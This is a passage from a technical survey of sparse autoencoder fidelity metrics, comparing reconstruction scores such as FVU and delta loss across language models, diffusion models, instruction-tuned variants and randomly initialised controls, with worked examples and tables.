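The Qwen3-8B row also depends on the cutoff for discarding long activations, which *Qwen-Scope* does not specify. At layer 30, with $k = 50$, removing activations longer than ten times the median removes 0.8% of the tokens and raises total FVU from 0.07 to 0.28. A cutoff of twenty times the median removes nothing there, so the score stays at 0.07. At layer 7, removing 0.8% of the tokens instead lowers total FVU from 1.02 to 0.24. The choice of cutoff alone could therefore place the layer-30 SAE far ahead of most of the table or in the middle of it.

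### Equal width and training, unequal sparsity

Scores from different models aren't comparable if sparsity varies, even when every autoencoder is trained with the same recipe. The following invented example uses ReLU autoencoders of the same width, trained for the same number of steps on three subject models.

| | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw squared error | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
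| Variance of the activations | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| FVU | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Latents active per token | 8% | 16% | 32% |

Model E has the lowest raw error, but dividing by the variance reverses the whole order.

The FVUs are also inconclusive. The autoencoder with the most active latents has the lowest FVU, and differences in sparsity alone would produce the same order. If model G had 768 dimensions, as GPT-2 small does, then in any autoencoder with more than 2,400 latents, 32% of the latents would outnumber the dimensions. A reconstruction with that many terms can be accurate even when the activations have no sparse structure.

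In a usable version of this experiment, researchers would train each model's autoencoders at several sparsity penalties and compare normalised errors at the same L0. Even then, the result would depend on whether they matched L0 in absolute terms or relative to the activation's dimension.

### Sets that differ mainly in the subject model

Qwen-Scope contains some of the best-matched SAEs because its developers used one pipeline for models that happen to share dimensions. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) uses one recipe to train SAEs on four models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) does the same for Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which does not use attention.

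| Subject models | Held constant | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Dimension 4,096, 64K latents, $k$ of 50 or 100 | 36 or 32 layers |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Dimension 2,048, 32K latents, $k$ of 50 | 24 to 48 layers, dense or mixture-of-experts |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B | TopK design, 16K latents, training text | Dimension (3,584 or 4,096), tokenizer |
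| Pythia-160M, Mamba-130M | Dimension 768, 24,576 latents, tokenizer, pretraining data | 12 or 24 layers, achieved sparsity |

The second row looks especially useful because all four models have residual streams of the same dimension, even though the two mixture-of-experts models are more than ten times the size of the two dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLP blocks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Comparing these four sets of SAEs would therefore separate the effect of model size from the effect of activation vector length, which ordinary comparisons of model size can't do.

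*Qwen-Scope* reports that activations with extreme norms occur most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, mainly at the first token. The same filter therefore removes more activations from some models than from others. An evaluator would have to apply one explicit filtering rule to every model and report content FVU alongside total FVU. The training description for these SAEs gives no fidelity scores, so someone would have to run the comparison.

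Other pairs look well matched but differ in ways that affect the comparison. Qwen-Scope includes the pretrained Qwen3-8B and the Qwen3-Instruct suite includes its instruction-tuned version, both with about 65,000 latents. A difference in their scores can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone, because Qwen-Scope uses TopK with 50 or 100 active latents and in-house text, while the Qwen3-Instruct suite uses JumpReLU with a target L0 of 160 and educational web pages. The suites also overlap at only the first nine layers.

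### Pythia and Mamba

Mamba-130M is a state-space model. A transformer's attention blocks can look back at every earlier token, while each Mamba layer keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state, and updates it one token at a time:

$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, $c_i$ is a blend of that token and the few before it, and $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. $F_a$ determines how much of each old entry the layer keeps, and $F_b$ determines what it adds. The layer then reads from the state, multiplies the result by a gate and adds it to a residual stream, so researchers can train SAEs on Mamba in the same way as on a transformer. One Mamba layer replaces both an attention block and an MLP block, and Mamba-130M has 24 layers where Pythia-160M has 12.

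Wang, Ge and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty after every layer of both Pythia and Mamba. For their main comparison, they matched each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens of web text. They then repeated the search in two easier cases.

| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
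| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the average correlation only slightly more than retraining the transformer did. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95. Repeating the experiment with RWKV-169M, another model without attention, gave similar but slightly lower correlations.

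The search in Mamba covered twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate latents, which should raise the best correlation somewhat. That probably doesn't explain the result, because matching in the other direction, from Mamba to Pythia, gave even higher correlations. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute those higher correlations to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, such as those that respond to a single token, because simple latents are the easiest to match.

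High correlations between latents don't imply equal fidelity. Correlation ignores scale and doesn't measure the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose the same thousand concepts account for all the structured variance in both models, but Mamba's activations contain twice as much unstructured variance. The two SAEs could then have perfectly matched latents and very different FVUs.

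Still, this pair would be good for measuring fidelity across designs. The shared tokenizer means that delta loss needs no conversion, and with the shared dimension, equal width is also equal expansion factor. Researchers would have to tune the L1 penalties until L0 matched, since the same penalty can produce different sparsity in different models. They would also have to pair the layers. The matches suggest pairing them by relative depth, since the best matches for latents from Pythia's layer $l$ were mostly around Mamba's layer $2l$, which is the same fraction of the depth.

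### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, so they write text from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order, using the visible tokens on both sides. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with autoregressive baselines of similar size.

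| | Dream-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE design | TopK, 16K latents | TopK, 16K latents |
| Site | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Layers | 1, 5, 10, 14, 23, 27 | 1, 6, 11, 16, 26, 30 |
| Training text | The Common Pile | The Common Pile |

For the diffusion models, they also had to decide which activations to use. They trained one kind of SAE only on masked positions and another only on visible ones. Autoregressive models don't have this distinction.

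In Dream, splicing in an SAE with a small L0 at an early layer lowered the loss. LLaDA showed the same pattern. In the autoregressive models the effect was absent or much weaker, and splicing normally raised the loss. But the two losses are different quantities. To compute the diffusion loss, one picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and scores the model's guesses at the hidden tokens:

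$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right].$$

A text of two tokens shows how this relates to next-token loss. Both tokens are hidden with probability $t^2$, and only the first, or only the second, with probability $t(1-t)$. After weighting by $1/t$ and averaging over $t$, each of these cases has a weight of one half. Collecting the terms gives

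$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\bigl[-\log p(x_1) - \log p(x_2\mid x_1)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[-\log p(x_2) - \log p(x_1\mid x_2)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the ordinary left-to-right loss, and the second is the loss from reading the text backwards. The diffusion loss is the average of the two.

Suppose that in the text "New York", "New" has probability 1/64 and "York" after "New" has probability 1/4. Suppose also that "York" alone has probability 1/128 and "New" before "York" has probability 1/2. The total is 8 bits in either order, so next-token and diffusion models have the same clean loss. If splicing then halves the probability of "York" after "New" and changes nothing else, next-token loss rises by 1 bit, but diffusion loss, which averages over both orders, rises by only half a bit. Equal delta losses in Dream, a diffusion model, and Qwen, a next-token model, would therefore not mean equal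 damage.

A negative delta loss means the SAE changed the model's predictions and the change happened to help, so it shouldn't count as better than perfect reconstruction. Delta loss may therefore be least useful as a measure of fidelity in the early layers of Dream, where the sparsest SAEs lowered the loss. KL divergence between the clean and spliced predictions would measure how much the SAE changed them.

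The activation-level score doesn't make the comparison reliable either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, like He and colleagues, measure explained variance without subtracting the mean. Every masked position enters the network as the same vector, so activations at masked positions in early layers probably share a large common part, which counts as explained variance under this formula. In Qwen-2.5-7B, massive activations could also inflate the score.

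### From a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and answers. The tokenizer, dimensions and number of layers normally stay the same, and only the weights and the kind of text differ. Comparing scores between the two models therefore avoids most of the obstacles to comparing different families.

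Wang, Jiang and colleagues used Dream to test whether an SAE still works after its model is instruction-tuned. They trained one SAE on the pretrained model and another, with identical settings, on the instruction-tuned model, then spliced each into the instruction-tuned model. The two SAEs behaved almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but their delta losses differed at layer 27, the deepest layer tested.

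A repeat of the test used 30-token answers generated by the instruction-tuned model. The SAE from the pretrained model still worked at the shallow and middle layers, but at layer 27 it raised the loss much more than the other SAE did. The two SAEs had already diverged at that layer on ordinary masked text, so unfamiliar chat text can't be the whole cause, and the change in weights seems to be part of it. These results come from one diffusion model, and an autoregressive model might change at other depths.

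For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each SAE for an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model from the SAE for the corresponding pretrained model, then trained it further on chats. The chats paired user prompts from two public collections with replies written by the Gemma models. The paper cites earlier Google DeepMind results in which SAEs kept their reconstruction quality and interpretability after such a transfer. Lieberum and colleagues had also released SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B so that others could compare it with the pretrained version.

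Comparing the two sets of Gemma 3 SAEs would confound the change in weights, the change in text and the extra training. To separate the effects of weights and text, a researcher could run the pretrained SAE, without further training, in both models on both kinds of text. Here are invented delta losses for that experiment.

| | Web text | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.11 | 0.20 |

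In this example the new weights alone add 0.01 and the new text alone adds 0.04, but together they add 0.10. Testing only the bottom-right cell would show that the SAE had become twice as harmful, but not why. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for both versions of all five model sizes, so repeating the four measurements at each size could show whether transfer gets harder as models grow.

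## Do untrained language models score as well as trained ones?

Untrained models often score as well as trained ones on some common metrics. SAEs reconstruct the activations of Pythia models with random weights about as well as those of trained ones, and automated interpretability scores are also similar. Trained and untrained models score differently on other tests, especially those that depend on more than the current token.

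An untrained language model serves as a null model, a comparison case that lacks the thing under study. Its weights are random, so its activations can't contain anything learned from text. If SAEs left 20% of the variance unexplained in both a trained model and an untrained copy, that figure couldn't measure what training had added, though it might still measure how well the SAEs fit their data. A difference between the two models' scores would be harder to interpret, because training also changes the lengths of activations and can create massive activations.

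### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared four variants of each model, along with a noise control.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
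| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original weights before training | Original, before training |
| Noise control | Trained | Fresh Gaussian noise at every token |

A token embedding is the vector that represents a token at the network's input. In the random models, a given token always has the same embedding, even if that embedding is meaningless. In the noise control, a token gets a new vector each time it occurs, so the input contains no information about the text.

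Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, using $k = 32$, an expansion factor of 64 and 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open pretraining dataset. They trained them at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B.

The fidelity results appear as curves, not tables. Across model sizes and layers, variance explained and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between an activation and its reconstruction) were broadly similar for the trained and random models. Both scores were often far lower for the noise control. Reconstruction error tended to fall with depth in the trained and random models but to rise in the control.

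The re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, especially in the L1 norms of the sparse codes in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights. How closely a null model resembles the trained model can therefore depend on the randomisation method.

In their summary, the random models were closer to the trained model than to the noise control. This is a fairly weak standard in large models, where noise is so hard to reconstruct that a random model could score well below the trained one and still be closer to it than to the control. By the rough formula for random latents given earlier, an SAE with these settings would explain about 46% of the variance of pure noise in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, but only 12% in Pythia-6.9B's 4,096.

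PC1 complicates the comparison further, because it can account for most of the variance in trained Pythia models. Random weights probably don't produce massive activations, so the trained and random models might score similarly on variance explained for different reasons. Comparing content FVU would show whether the similarity holds outside PC1.

The results don't seem to come from poor SAE training. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns with a billion training tokens on the 70M and 410M models, and with expansion factors of 16 to 128 on the 160M model.

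### Automated interpretability scores

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe them. They then gave the same model each latent's description and passages with certain tokens marked, and had it predict whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

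The trained and random models had similar scores at every size, while the noise control stayed near chance. Scores generally fell with depth in the 70M, 160M and 410M models, but not in the 1B model. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's scores fell in the later layers. Larger models scored higher in every version except the control.

The increase with size may be partly due to the larger number of latents. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while an expansion factor of 64 gives 32,768 latents in the smallest model and 262,144 in the largest. The largest SAEs could therefore give every token its own latent and still have most of them left over. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to describe.

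Fidelity scores were better than interpretability scores at identifying a poor autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with an expansion factor of only 2 and four active latents per token had clearly lower variance explained and loss recovered than the standard one, but similar interpretability scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the describing and scoring. Heap and colleagues avoided that problem by using one procedure for all five versions.

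Heap and colleagues titled their 2025 preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The ICLR 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, emphasizes the metrics and limits the claim to "many settings". They now say explicitly that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that average scores can fail to show this difference.

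### Why loss recovered fails on a random model

Loss recovered is meaningful only for the trained model, because the metric divides by how much zero ablation raises the model's loss. A random model predicts text badly even without an SAE spliced in, so that difference can be close to zero or negative.

Suppose a random model has a clean loss of 10.85 nats and splicing in the SAE raises it to 10.86. If zero ablation gives a loss of 10.87, the SAE recovers $1 - 0.01/0.02$, or 50%. If zero ablation gives 10.83, the same SAE recovers $1 - 0.01/(-0.02)$, or 150%, so a change of 0.04 nats in a meaningless baseline triples the score.

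Delta loss avoids the division, but a small value would show only that the untrained model predicts about as poorly with the SAE's reconstructions as without them. KL divergence would be more informative, even though the predictions it compares are random.

### What token entropy separated

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models' latents were simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over the vocabulary. Let $p_v$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, across the passages that activate it most strongly. The token entropy is

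$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v .$$

It is zero if the latent is active on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens.

Entropy was consistently high in the noise control. In the trained models, it rose with depth as latents became less tied to individual tokens. The random models tended to have lower entropy than either and did not show the trained models' increase in complexity at later layers.

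In Pythia-6.9B with re-randomised weights and trained embeddings, a layer-28 latent was active on the token "lat", whether it came from "latimes" or the surname "Dovlatov". When the embeddings were also random, a layer-20 latent was active on "Stark" in the names of a town, a lighting company and a comic-book hero. In the trained model, by contrast, a layer-20 latent was active on parts of several celebrities' names, including Dunham and Jolie.

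The next table averages the published values for two sampled latents at each layer.

| Version and layer | Token entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Trained, 4 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Trained, 8 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Trained, 12 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Trained, 16 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Trained, 20 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Trained, 24 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Trained, 28 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Noise control, 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
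| Noise control, 4 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Two latents per layer are too few to establish a trend, but they show why entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction. The noise control has high entropy because its latents don't respond to anything recognisable in the text. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against interpretability. In the random models, latents active on more tokens were generally harder to explain. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, such as the one for celebrities' names (entropy 0.64, AUROC 0.90).

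### Why random networks have sparse structure

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for the random models' scores. Text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may create such structure themselves.

The first explanation is easiest to see for a single matrix. Suppose each input $x$ combines a few active features, listed in a sparse vector $z$, with some noise:

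$$x = Dz + \varepsilon .$$

The columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes the feature directions, but the same few features remain active. An SAE could learn the new directions and reconstruct $Wx$ with the same number of active latents as it needed for $x$. In a language model, the simplest such feature is the identity of the current token. A random network gives each token a recognisable vector, although mixing in earlier tokens makes it harder to recognise.

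Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a two-layer MLP with random weights on artificial data. They generated 10,000 vectors in 256 dimensions from 512 known features, with about five features active in each vector. They passed these vectors through the MLP, along with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. They then trained ReLU autoencoders with different L1 penalties on the MLP's inputs and outputs.

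At the random MLP's input, the SAEs needed much less activity to explain a given share of the variance in the structured data than in the noise. At its output, the gap was much smaller, and the SAEs could reconstruct even the transformed noise fairly sparsely, so the MLP had evidently created some of the sparse structure.

The same experiment on GloVe word vectors, which are built from how often words appear near each other in text, gave a smaller gap between real vectors and matching noise. Passing either the real vectors or the noise through a random MLP again made sparse reconstruction easier. These results support both explanations, but Heap and colleagues leave open which one matters more in random transformers. The toy experiments can't determine this because their networks have no attention or residual stream.

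### Tests that tell trained and random models apart

Board games provide a harder test because the state of the board depends on the whole game so far. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used two transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million artificial Othello games. The chess model was given only written moves, yet it predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could recover the board state from its activations.

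The study scored SAEs by whether their latents identified board properties, such as a knight on a particular square. The trained models did better than random-weight versions, which fits Heap and colleagues' account of random networks. Latents that identify the latest move are easy to obtain from random weights, but they don't reveal where every piece stands.

Even this test can give misleadingly high scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the best chess SAEs scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board. At layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares. A latent can predict those pieces partly by detecting that a game has just begun.

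Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had also found a difference between trained and randomised weights in a one-layer language model. With randomised weights, many latents responded to single tokens such as "file" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. This agrees with the token-entropy results more than it contradicts Heap and colleagues, since a latent for "file" gets a high automated score but a person looking for learned concepts would rate it low.

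*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), from some of the same researchers as the Pythia study, measures computation instead of reconstruction. It places one SAE at the input of an MLP and another at its output, then measures how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix called the Jacobian, which is sparse if each output latent depends on only a few input latents. The Jacobians were always substantially sparser in trained networks than in random networks, and training the SAEs to make the Jacobians sparse helped more in the trained networks.

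*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on a trained image encoder with SAEs on an encoder with random weights. The SAEs explained 89% to 94% of the variance for the trained encoder and 59% to 92% for the random one, so the ranges overlapped. The best classification AUROC was about 0.82 for SAEs on the trained encoder but only 0.65 for those on the random one.

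### Randomising the autoencoder instead

A complementary control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three such baselines.

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value and trains the encoder.
- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder directions random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
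- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

The SAEs had an expansion factor of 32 and were trained on 500 million tokens of web text. Here is the variance explained by BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160, using the initialisation chosen for each baseline in the main experiments.

| Subject model and layer | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
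|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 19 | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |

The soft-frozen SAEs left 45% to 66% more variance unexplained than fully trained SAEs in these three settings, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate the fidelity results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. The soft-frozen versions of the newer designs did roughly equal a fully trained ReLU autoencoder.

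An SAE with a frozen random decoder can explain much of the variance just by choosing well from a large dictionary of random directions. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions and 160 active latents, the rough formula for pure noise predicts that an SAE will explain about 46% of the variance. The measured value for uniformly random directions at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was 43%.

The soft-frozen decoder also learns more than its name suggests. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the latent may move to

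$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u .$$

A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature, but a soft-frozen latent can reach about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. This rules out close alignment but still allows substantial partial alignment.

Restricting the movement further lowered fidelity steadily at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

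| Minimum cosine with the starting direction | Largest learned component | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 |

Fidelity therefore depended on how much the decoder could learn, while other scores were less sensitive to it. With a minimum cosine of 0.8, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.728 on RAVEL and the fully trained one scored 0.720. Some of the RAVEL matches elsewhere mean little. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. An SAE that changes no facts would score about one half, because the RAVEL score also counts whether other facts stay unchanged.

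Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores are not enough to show that latents are meaningful. They present this as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general. Their experiments on artificial data support the conclusion. They built activations from 3,200 known features with widely varying frequencies and trained SAEs with the correct width and L0. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

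Reconstruction was more informative on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. At an L0 of 20, the four architectures ranked in the same order by variance explained as by the average match between their latents and the true features. At an L0 of 100, the two rankings differed only in the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, whose scores were nearly equal on both measures. These rankings compare autoencoders on identical data, so they support using fidelity to choose an SAE but do not show that fidelity can detect what a language model has learned.

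## Can any fidelity metric rank language models?

The evidence so far doesn't support ranking language models by any fidelity metric. Total FVU and loss recovered fail basic requirements. Content FVU and the exponent that relates error to SAE width do better, but their main problem is a lack of evidence. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on how to reliably measure even the quality of SAEs. Ranking subject models is harder because the result must not depend on which SAE researchers trained.

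### Four tests

A ranking of language models would have to pass four tests.

- Common units: the same score has to mean the same thing in every model.
- Stable order: the order of the models has to survive changes of L0, width, layer, seed, SAE architecture and text. The scores may change, as long as they change by similar amounts in every model.
- Untrained controls: the score has to separate a trained model from a copy with random weights. Otherwise it may only measure something about the text or the network's design.
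- Independent agreement: the order has to match something that researchers can measure without an SAE, such as loss on held-out text, benchmark results or the number of training steps.

A score also can't rank models if researchers used it to choose the SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used three language models, GELU-1L, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and picked the SAE settings whose explained variance came closest to 90%. That was reasonable for comparing ways of combining SAEs, but it makes the three models nearly tie on explained variance by design. The L0 needed to reach 90% could still differ between models, but each model also had its own SAE architecture, so a difference in L0 couldn't be attributed to the language model alone.

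In the next table, "fails" marks a negative result, and "no data" means that the SAE studies behind the table didn't make the comparison.

| Score | Common units | Stable order | Untrained controls | Independent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total FVU | Fails, because PC1 sets the scale | Fails when passage length changes | Fails in Pythia | Almost none with clean loss |
| Content FVU | Mostly passes | Survives seeds, but not layers in one pair of models | No data | Strong with clean loss, but dimension could explain it |
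| Loss recovered | Fails, because of the zero-ablation baseline | Fails across layers | Meaningless for random weights | No data |
| Delta loss per byte | Passes | Doubtful across layers | Uninformative | No data per byte |
| Compute-equivalent loss | Passes for one site and depth | No data | Undefined | No data |
| Width exponent | Passes | Varies more between layers than between models | No data for language models | Worse in larger models of one family |
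| Error floor | Partly passes | Depends on the fitted formula | No data | Follows geometry at six Gemma 2 layers |

Compute-equivalent loss is undefined for an untrained model because that model used no pretraining compute.

### Total and content FVU rank models differently

Total and content FVU are computed from the same reconstructions, so comparing the model rankings they produce is a simple check. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan report both scores for nine models under one recipe. Below, rank 1 is the lowest error, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

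| Subject model | Rank by total FVU | Rank by content FVU | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | 9 | −8 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 7 | −4 | 16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Pythia-70M | 7 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 160. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is therefore

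$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 160}{9 \times 80} = -0.33 .$$

The two scores order these SAEs differently, so treating both as rankings of the models gives contradictory answers, but the correlation is too weak to show that the scores are opposed. With nine models, it would have to be above about 0.7 or below about −0.7 to differ from zero at the 5% level, and leaving out Qwen changes it to −0.05.

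Total FVU ranks the models in almost the same order as PC1's share of the variance (rank correlation 0.98), which anyone can compute without training an SAE. This is good evidence against using total FVU to rank models, but it doesn't show that content FVU ranks them correctly. Content FVU could still depend on the layer, the recipe or the length of the activation vector.

Delta loss ranks the models in a third order. Measured in nats per token, it has a rank correlation of −0.08 with total FVU and 0.15 with content FVU. Different tokenizers can't fully explain the disagreement, because it also appears within the Pythia family, whose models share a tokenizer. Content FVU is lowest in Pythia-70M and rises with model size, but delta loss is lowest in Pythia-1.4B, at 0.108 nats, compared with 0.176 in the 70M model and 0.238 in the 6.9B model.

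### Does the order survive other settings?

Random seeds are a minor problem for content FVU. Across five seeds, Delisle and Tan found a standard deviation of only 0.0003 for GPT-2, far less than the gap of 0.008 between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the model with the closest score. The standard deviation was much larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, at about 0.008 across three seeds.

The autoencoder's settings matter more. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten initialisations, the median content FVU changed as follows.

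| GPT-2 autoencoder | Content FVU |
|---|---|
| Standard, $k = 64$ and 3,072 latents | 0.149 |
| $k = 32$ | 0.183 |
| $k = 128$ | 0.113 |
| Half the width | 0.176 |
| Double the width | 0.131 |

Moving from $k = 128$ to $k = 32$ raises GPT-2's content FVU by a factor of 1.6. Across all nine models at fixed settings, the highest content FVU is 2.9 times the lowest. A fourfold mismatch in sparsity could therefore reverse the order of many pairs of models. This sweep covers only GPT-2, so it doesn't test whether the ranking would stay the same if every model used $k = 32$.

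With JumpReLU autoencoders that learned their thresholds, content FVU was 0.163 in GPT-2 and 0.236 in Pythia-1.4B, so the two models rank in the same order as with TopK. This is only a little evidence that the ranking holds across SAE architectures, because the two models are far apart and therefore easy to rank.

Layers are a harder test for a fidelity metric. The released SAEs that Delisle and Tan scored include some for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, which are convenient to compare because both have 26 layers. The SAEs below have 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 60, except that the 0.233 is interpolated between SAEs with L0s of 38 and 74.

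| Layers compared | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 0.159 | 0.106 |
| 12 and 13 | 0.233 | 0.248 |
| 22 and 22 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

Gemma 3 1B is clearly easier to reconstruct at the early layer, while Gemma 2 2B is slightly easier at the two later ones. The two suites differ in design and training text, which could account for the small gaps at the later layers. Still, a study that sampled only one layer would have ranked either model first, depending on the layer.

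### What happens with untrained models?

Heap and colleagues found similar fidelity for trained and random Pythia models. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that TopK autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance on trained and untrained copies of Pythia-70M. The paper suggests that training only gives activations a structure better suited to producing language, without making them more statistically regular.

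Equal variance explained doesn't establish that, because PC1's share of the variance can differ greatly between the two copies. Delisle and Tan measured this share in Pythia-160M and in three randomly initialised versions on the same text. At layer 6, PC1 accounted for 92.4% of the variance in the trained model and about 4% in the untrained ones. Its share did not exceed 5.1% at any layer of the untrained models.

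Suppose SAEs on both versions had a total FVU of 0.05 and reconstructed PC1 perfectly. Content FVU would be $0.05/0.076 = 0.66$ in the trained model and $0.05/0.96 = 0.05$ in the untrained one. The models would tie on total FVU, but the trained model's SAE would miss about thirteen times as large a share of the variance outside PC1. On passages of 2,049 tokens, where PC1 accounted for 33% of the variance in the trained Pythia-160M, the ratio would be only about 1.4.

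Content FVU might therefore separate trained from untrained models where total FVU doesn't. If so, the trained model's activations might well be harder to reconstruct. Calculating content FVU for Heap and colleagues' trained and random models would test this without training new SAEs, provided their SAEs and activations are still available.

### Fidelity and capability

Delisle and Tan's appendix gives the clean loss of the same nine models on Wikipedia text, though they didn't set out to relate fidelity to capability. Clean loss is a crude measure of capability, and differences between tokenizers affect it. Losses here are in nats per token.

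| Subject model | Dimension | Clean loss | Delta loss | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4.54 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
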